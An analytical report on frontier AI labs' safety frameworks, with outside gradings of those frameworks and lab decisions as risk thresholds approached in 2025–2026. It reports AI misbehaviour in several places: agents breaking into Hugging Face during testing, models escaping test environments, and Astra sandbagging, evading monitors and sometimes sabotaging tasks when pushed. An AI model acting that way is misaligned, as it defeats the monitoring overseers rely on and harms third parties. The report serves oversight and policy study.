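| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

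Amodei offered nine examples of his own, all of which he said had cost Anthropic commercially:

- It helped to pass SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version.
- It applied strict biological safeguards, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against it.
- It had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, while it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks.
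- It published an essay calling for stronger AI policy.
- It clashed with the US Department of War.
- It supported controls on chip exports.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- It published extensive reports on its models and their risks.
- It contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one.

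The two lists mostly address whether Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices. A race to the top also requires other companies to respond, and few of Amodei's examples include evidence that they did. The biological safeguards come closest to providing it. Anthropic wrote in February that some companies had introduced similar filters, but Amodei also says that rivals use the strictness of Anthropic's filters to win customers. Both can be true if companies copy the idea of filtering and then compete by blocking less.

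OpenAI may have followed Anthropic in publishing a separate compliance framework, the example Calvin gives. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework came out in May 2026, after Anthropic's document. However, both companies had new legal duties to meet, which could explain the similarity without any copying.

### Which claims the documents can check

Outsiders can confirm from dated texts, without trusting Calvin or Amodei, that Anthropic published the first framework, that OpenAI and Google followed, and that RSP 3.0 dropped the general promise to stop. They can also check whether a compliance framework contains rules on internal use.

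Outsiders can check only part of the Mythos example. Customers know when they gained access in June, but the February date and the reason for the wait come from Anthropic. Amodei estimated the size of the lead Anthropic gave up, and he couldn't be sure of it without knowing what rivals had ready at the time.

The recruitment story rests almost entirely on Amodei's testimony. He is well placed to know why people joined Anthropic, but less so to know why another company changed its policy. He does not say what X was, which companies responded or when, so nobody can match his account to a clause in a rival's framework. Confirmation from a rival's recruiters, or internal messages linking a lost candidate to a policy change, would make the claim much stronger.

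He also has an obvious interest in believing it. If Anthropic's example has little effect on other companies, it is harder to justify building frontier models to make the industry safer. His interest does not make his account false, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence.

### Did strict features spread further?

The strict features in the first RSP have spread most widely. By December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks and protection for model weights in eleven. No looser feature is known to have spread as widely, although nobody has counted the looser features as systematically.

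Among the features that came later, labs adopted the stricter and looser ones at much more similar rates. Apart from the first RSP's features and safety cases, the table contains five stricter and five looser features. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later adopted the stricter ones four times in total and the looser ones six times. Without the three features that date from February 2026, the stricter features average 1.3 adoptions each and the looser ones 1.5. One more row in the table could reverse that difference, and a count gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as an exception for careless rivals.

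The lags do not show that either kind of change spread faster. OpenAI has revised its framework only once, in April 2025, so everything it might have taken from Anthropic's October 2024 version has the same six-month lag. Google took four months to drop self-copying, at least eleven to add rules for internal use, and up to eighteen to make allowances for rivals' weaker safeguards.

The evidence of copying is also stronger for some features than others. OpenAI's two reports have names much like those of Anthropic's, which suggests that at least one stricter practice passed directly between rivals. All three companies gave models' ability to copy themselves a smaller role within six months, but they were studying similar models and could have reached the same view independently. The dates support Amodei's claim that good practices can spread, but since October 2024 exceptions and omissions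 have spread about as widely.

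## What outside graders find in the documents

A count of which clauses spread also doesn't show whether a company wrote "will" or "may". Several outside groups have tried to measure how much each framework contains and how firmly it binds the company. Their results differ, partly because they looked for different things.

### Nine elements in twelve policies

METR checked the twelve frameworks in force in December 2025 for nine elements. All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy, but only eight give conditions for halting development. Seven, the fewest for any element, say they intend to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

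In a tally of METR's lists, six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. On this measure, the leading labs' frameworks had fully converged by the end of 2025.

But METR recorded only whether an element was present. Meta's promise to stop development, which applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, counts the same as the broader promise Anthropic made at the time. Cohere gets credit for deployment safeguards although its framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs more than with catastrophes. METR notes that some of the policies differ substantially.

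### Sixty-five criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies much more strictly. The researchers, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework as follows:

1. A researcher compares the text with a checklist for each criterion.
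2. The researcher gives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. "We may consider" earns less than "we will".
3. Two more researchers check that the scores are consistent across companies.
4. The team weights the criteria by importance and averages them within four dimensions, which count equally towards the total.

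One criterion is whether a company has described the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI scored 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google scored 10% because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it. A related criterion is whether a company states a probability as well as a severity, and no company scored above 10% on it. OpenAI, for example, puts numbers on severe harm but does not say how low its probability must be.

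Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers also calculated a composite from the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
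| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A company that copied the best clause on every subject would therefore score 54%, three times the median. Even Anthropic scores less than two-thirds of that. The labs have borrowed the structure of one another's frameworks but have not copied many of the details. G42 has a management committee dedicated to AI risk, a criterion on which nine of the other eleven companies scored zero. Nvidia promises regular safety drills, and Amazon names the encryption standards that protect its models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

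The gap is widest in governance. Copying should be easiest there, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are not adopting these practices. In risk analysis, even the composite is low, perhaps because nobody has worked out good methods to copy.

The composite probably exaggerates how much companies could borrow from one another. Suppose twelve frameworks are equally good, and a grader gives each one 25% on a criterion three times in four, and 50% the rest of the time because of an ambiguous sentence. Each framework would average about 31%, but at least one of the twelve would get 50% on about 97% of the criteria. The composite would therefore be about 49%, even though no company had anything worth copying. The consistency checks should keep such noise well below this level. A second problem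 is that a company with weaker models can promise more, because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They graded what companies wrote rather than what they did, and checked that a process existed without judging its quality, so a company could score well for defining a threshold that was far too high. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third with 24%, to write its framework. Anthropic's score is for RSP 2.2, which was written before the company dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic led OpenAI by a single point, so a new grading could easily reverse their order.

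### Two companies graded twice

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including research papers. The later study used only the frameworks, so a change in a company's score between the two editions would mean little. But xAI and Google replaced their frameworks while the later study was under way, and both lost points when the researchers rescored them on the same criteria.

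In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. In the August version, it says only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also committed in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but now says only that it "may" do so.

Google's scores fell because of several changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its FSF:

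- Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI progress. Version 3.0 has no figure.
- Version 2.0 named three internal councils involved in governance. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".
- Version 2.0 said that Google would update a safety case through red-teaming and revised threat models. Under version 3.0, Google may update it "if deemed necessary".
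- Version 3.0 let Google weigh its models' added risk against competitors' when deciding on a release, which version 2.0 did not.

The last change dates Google's allowance for rivals to September 2025, 11 months after Anthropic's footnote.

These changes are the closest thing to a downward ratchet in any of the gradings. Google's next version, in April 2026, still had no figure for research progress and no named councils, and it kept an allowance for rivals. But the ratchet applies to particular clauses, not the whole framework. The researchers' comparison lists only changes that lowered scores. Version 3.0 also added manipulation as an area of danger, which made Google the only company to cover all four areas they looked for. Version 3.1 then recommended stronger security. The study covers only one revision of xAI's framework, which is not enough to show a ratchet.

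### What OpenAI's text allows

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied a different method to PF version 2. The method comes from the study of designed objects and distinguishes what an object makes people do from what it merely lets them do. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. They sorted OpenAI's clauses by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action, and by who would take that action.

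They also compared the dangers OpenAI tests for with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They reached three conclusions:

- The framework requests testing in only three of the 24 categories, and even there only for some of the risks. It demands no testing at all.
- By removing the old "medium" level, it encourages OpenAI to release models that would once have received that rating.
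- It allows the chief executive to reject the safety advisers' recommendations or to decide without them.

The third conclusion is the strongest, because OpenAI states plainly that the advisers cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, but Coggins and colleagues classify this as a request too, since nothing forces the board to act.

The first conclusion is less informative than it sounds. Many of the 24 categories, such as inequality and environmental harm, are outside the scope of a framework for sudden catastrophes. Coggins and colleagues also argue that the framework requires nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same objection applies to any company's voluntary policy, so the result cannot show whether OpenAI's is weaker than Anthropic's or Google's. The second conclusion is also open to dispute. A "medium" rating had never triggered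 extra safeguards, so removing it left OpenAI as free to release such models as before.

Stelling and colleagues read the same provisions far more favourably. They gave OpenAI 90% for both its advisory group and its oversight by a board committee, the highest or joint highest score on each criterion. For those scores they assessed whether OpenAI had created the right bodies, while the other team assessed whether those bodies could stop anyone. Stelling and colleagues did notice that the chief executive can bypass the advisers, and gave the advisory group only 50% for its power to challenge management.

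### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than the frameworks. The institute, which campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI, collects public evidence and survey answers on each company. Seven outside experts then grade the company from A to F in six areas, including its safety framework. They choose their own weights. The institute averages their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts agreed.

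The table shows the overall grades in the two latest editions and the July 2026 grade for safety frameworks alone.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
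| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

These columns don't establish a trend. The index covered six companies in 2024, seven in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. The December edition used 35 indicators, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Index Scorecard Ranks Major AI Companies on Safety*, and the July 2026 edition used 37. A company's grade could therefore change even if its conduct did not. OpenAI's fall is also tiny. Its July 2026 score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that the Future of Life Institute requires for a C+.

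The companies' order within one edition is safer to use, because the experts judged them all at the same time. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the July 2025 edition. Stricter marking alone could not explain that change, though new indicators could have favoured one of the two companies.

In the commentary to its July 2026 edition, the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The cases differ more than this suggests. Anthropic withdrew a general promise, OpenAI kept its instruction to halt at Critical, and Google had never made a firm promise to pause.

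Even so, the panel gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework, while urging it to reverse the change. A company can top the index while lowering its own standard, as long as it stays ahead of its rivals.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose strategy chief, Nathan Calvin, challenged Amodei in October. The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey are all among the five lowest-ranked. They may be less careful, or they may have given the panel less evidence to credit. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave safety controls to the customer.

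The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades do not cover OpenAI's announcement that it would rewrite the PF, or Anthropic's pause in new releases in November.

### Where the graders disagree

Three of the exercises graded the same five leading developers. The first two columns of results cover the frameworks of late 2025, and the third covers those of mid-2026.

| Company | Elements found by METR, out of nine | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks grade from the Future of Life Institute |
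|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |

The graders agree that xAI is the weakest of the five, and the two that give scores or grades put Anthropic first. The graders disagree about Meta and Google. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with explicit threat scenarios and mark Google down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They report that AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute such differences to evidence outside the frameworks, including safety research. The Future of Life Institute also looks beyond the documents. It gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one, and says those grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

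The disagreement about stopping development is more serious. METR lists eight companies with conditions for halting it. Stelling and colleagues gave only four companies 50% or more for a policy of putting development on hold. One of the four, xAI, is not on METR's list, and it earned its score by writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Five companies on METR's list, including Google and Microsoft, scored 25% or less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are the only companies that both groups credit with such a policy, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise.

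### Checking a Risk Report

Anthropic replaced some of its firm promises with disclosure, so it matters whether anyone can check what it discloses. METR has tried to check it several times. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes.

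That section of Anthropic's August report rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, and another is that undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reviewer can accept one step of such an argument and reject the next, which isn't possible with a bare statement that the risk is acceptable.

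The METR team's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The graders had read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably and could not have known that they were doing so.

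Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, with no separate access to Anthropic's data, so they could test whether the conclusions followed from the evidence presented but not whether the evidence was complete.

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted text of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later one. METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to account for Anthropic's planned changes, still found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

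In November, METR used extensive non-public data to assess the same subject in the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These reviews show that outsiders can find real weaknesses when Anthropic gives them access, but they don't show that the reviewers are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor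 with such connections would have to step aside.

METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic, which suggests that METR doesn't merely approve what it reads. But Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The November terms were better for readers because, although Anthropic could still redact non-public information, METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

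The result of even a thorough, independent review would depend on the standard it applied. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the separate framework it wrote to comply with California law, because Anthropic designed that framework to be easy to pass.

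## What labs did when their own thresholds came near

A framework requires little of a company until one of its models comes close to a threshold. All three leading labs first reached that point in 2025, with thresholds for biological weapons. In 2026 the findings became more serious, and labs began to delay their own work.

### 2025: three biology warnings in ten weeks

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
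|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4, May | ChatGPT Agent, July | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August |
| Finding | Anthropic could no longer rule out serious help with known weapons | OpenAI treated it as High, without firm proof that it could help a novice | It reached an early-warning threshold, below the Critical level |
| What the framework required | ASL-3 safeguards, unless Anthropic could show that the model fell short | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | A closer examination |
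| What the company did | Applied ASL-3 and released the model | Added safeguards and released the model | Released the model with extra precautions |
| Nearest rule change | Narrower security standard, eight days before | New PF, three months before | New FSF, less than two months after |

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted while unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. At the time, the RSP required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise, which it could no longer do with Opus 4. Anthropic added filters for questions about weapons and limited how much data could leave the servers that held the model's weights.

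None of the three companies announced a pause, because each had safeguards ready. Anthropic had described its planned ASL-3 controls seven months earlier. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI publicly described the protections it would add, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). ChatGPT Agent received its High rating the next month.

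This is how the if-then structure is supposed to work. A company that prepares early can cross a threshold without stopping. The three findings also came so close together that no lab had to be careful alone for long.

Google had less to do than the others, because an early warning requires only more scrutiny. Earlier in 2025, it had also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks.

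All three companies changed their frameworks within about three months of their biology findings. Only Anthropic's change loosened the standard it was about to apply. OpenAI's new definition of High barely changed how a model that helps novices would be classified, and Google revised its framework after the release.

### A disputed cyber rating

OpenAI next approached its High threshold for cyberattacks. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later scored 76%, according to *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*. OpenAI began to prepare as though every new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High.

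The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when a model has High capability for cyberattacks, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the rule to cover only models that can also act alone for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so. It also said it had followed its full testing and approval process.

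The published text supports the Midas Project's reading. It makes the safeguards depend on a High cyber rating and large-scale internal use, and a separate rule covers models that act for long periods. OpenAI's Fouad Matin had also told reporters two months earlier that the "forcing function" behind the expected High ratings was a model's ability to work for extended periods. He may have had hours in mind, while the framework's rule concerned days or weeks. But OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided what it meant, and the framework gives nobody outside the company a way to challenge that decision.

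### February 2026: a threshold that was hard to rule out

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its entry-level research threshold. On 10 February 2026, it said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case on misalignment. Anthropic maintained that it had not. But when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report on every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day as its determination about the threshold. Anthropic therefore did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

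Two weeks later, RSP 3.0 removed both the threshold and the affirmative case. Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to apply, which looks suspicious, but crossing the threshold would have added fairly little to the company's obligations. The security standard attached to it was ASL-3, which Anthropic had introduced the year before, so the main extra duty was a document much like the one it had just published. Avoiding a costly pause is a more plausible motive for removing the stricter standards beyond this threshold than for removing the threshold itself.

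Anthropic still writes such reports, since its Risk Reports now cover the same danger. But under RSP 2.2, it would have broken its policy if it had released a model over the threshold without an adequate case. Now it must publish its assessment, but a weak assessment does not stop it from going ahead.

### Mythos: a delay without a threshold

The longest delay of 2026 was Anthropic's. By Amodei's account, the company had its Mythos-class models in February and kept them from general release until June while it strengthened its protections against cyberattacks. Its RSP did not require the delay because it had no threshold for cyberattacks. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that the cyber risks of these models "will not be the last that we must face" and that biological risks might soon follow.

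OpenAI was already releasing models it rated High for cyberattacks. It says it strengthened its protections with each launch, but it did not hold those models back for months. Anthropic's wait is therefore evidence that a lab will sometimes accept a delay that its main rival does not.

This evidence is limited, because a company can supply a model to selected customers before general release and so gives up less by waiting. The expense of running a very large model may also have been a factor, and outsiders cannot tell how much it mattered. Even so, readers comparing the two frameworks would have expected the opposite, because only OpenAI's had a cyber threshold.

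### Astra: the first Critical rating

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical; paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
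| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned training run on hold; promised to revise the PF |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The PF required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI presented its slowdown of Astra as a requirement of the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

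After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. The warning about Astra led to further restrictions. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, and a significant number of Astra projects remained paused until they met the new rules.

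Other work on Astra continued. Some training and tests already met the stricter requirements, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first. The safeguards caused delay, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

**Why Astra was Critical.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Models may have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a version from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. On that version, Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a malicious page.

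Four days after restarting the large training run for future versions of Astra, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. The official finding therefore never caused a halt by itself.

This order is defensible because a lab that waits for proof may act too late, and OpenAI began to act on 7 August, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI wrote the standard for ending the slowdown while it was preparing the release, so outsiders could not compare its safeguards with a standard set in advance.

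OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for hacking help in tests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and this calculation leaves out OpenAI's filters and account monitoring, which an attacker must also get past.

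OpenAI also tested whether the models would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave them very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

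OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI had seen this mostly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But OpenAI relied on monitoring as a backup in case training had failed, and that backup was weaker for Astra, the more dangerous model.

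The 18 August post gave no date for the revised Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still using the old levels in November, which suggests that the revised version had not yet taken effect.

Rivals had similar security problems that summer. Axios reported that Anthropic had found its own models had breached real systems during testing. Anthropic's RSP had no cyber threshold, so those breaches could not put a model over one.

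### November 2026: a threshold met in advance

Anthropic disclosed its most important threshold finding in documents for investors. It was about to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US securities regulator went through three versions in 15 days, as Zinner traced:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards.
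- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened in the past. The amended filing also stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress.
- **10 November:** It stated that it had determined that the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The final version also removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Yet the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be correct, because the safety report assesses one model while the filing predicts where Anthropic's research is heading.

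Just before the share sale, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary by Techkoll. Anthropic's documents support a fairly narrow reading of "activated". The company had met the threshold on the basis of an expectation, was "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. The RSP links this threshold to plans for closer monitoring, stronger security and alignment checks, but not to an automatic pause.

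Meeting the threshold could have triggered one of Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay. But one applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other only if every competitor near the threshold can show strong safety measures. Amodei wrote later that month that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic would struggle to show that it had a clear lead.

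The date of the finding is also open to dispute. Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but readers could not have known how close the figure was to 2. METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

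Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check the November finding. It depends on forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing those it had seen. Anthropic explained that some of the redacted material could help other developers speed up.

### What Anthropic paused

Amodei's essay of 30 November described three separate delays, which some news reports confused. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) said the six-week delay applied to a model's release. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei applies that delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of data.

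| What Anthropic delayed | Reason it gave | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until the filters improve |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No length given |
| Pretraining of the next model | Better security for its weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

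None of these delays stopped Anthropic from selling its existing models or doing other research. The company could extend the pretraining delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

As Amodei described them, none of the delays followed from a specific rule in the RSP. The policy requires filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, but Amodei measured the new filters against what the company thought "more capable models require", which suggests a higher standard. The reasons for delaying pretraining do overlap with the RSP's plans for a company that has met the research threshold, so the threshold finding may have influenced that decision without requiring it.

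At the same time, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Nolan reported that it would also try waiting 14 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Amodei proposed that the law he wants require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long.

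Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a real sacrifice. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. A third pointed to the reassignment of staff, which is a sacrifice whatever the training schedule. Anthropic has not published the schedule, so the objection remains unanswered. But it does not apply to the pause in general releases, which withholds products that customers would otherwise have had.

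How much a delay sets a lab back depends on how fast the field is moving. In the RSP's example, effective computing power grows ninefold a year, or by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, a full six-week stop would use up nearly half the lead. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model's training, so its loss was probably smaller. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect serious harm to the business, although other news may have contributed.

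### Why the pauses came when they did

The most visible pauses came after Anthropic withdrew its general pause commitment in February 2026. This timing seems to suggest that the commitment had little effect on Anthropic, but it doesn't show that labs in general behave better without one, because OpenAI still had an instruction to halt in force when it slowed work on Astra.

Anthropic's old promise required a pause only if safeguards were not ready. In 2025 they were ready, perhaps partly because of the promise. The lack of pauses before 2026 therefore does not show that the promise failed, since a company that prepares in time does not have to pause.

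Models also became more dangerous. A lab had much less reason to stop training in 2024, when its models could not break into well-protected systems. Greater danger could have caused both changes, by making pauses more necessary and making an open-ended promise to pause look more burdensome.

The PF explains part of OpenAI's conduct. The company added specific controls on the day it decided that Astra might be Critical, and it cited the PF as the reason. That timing would be hard to explain without the threshold. The RSP explains much less of what Anthropic did in 2026, since it didn't require the Mythos delay or, by Amodei's account, any of the November delays.

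**Incidents** explain OpenAI's two-week training pause, which the company linked to the Hugging Face break-in, though it denied that its wider safety measures were only a reaction to the break-in. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the pretraining delay. But he was writing after a summer in which several companies' models had escaped their test environments, and those escapes could have changed what Anthropic considered adequate.

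**Public pressure** was strongest in November. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement against Anthropic on the eve of its share sale. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the centre's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. Amodei published his essay 11 days later.

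The timing suggests that public pressure may have played a part, but he had already called for slower development in September (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Pressure could have influenced the decision itself, the choice to announce it, or neither. Public pressure is a weaker explanation for the Mythos delay, which ended in June, months before the protests.

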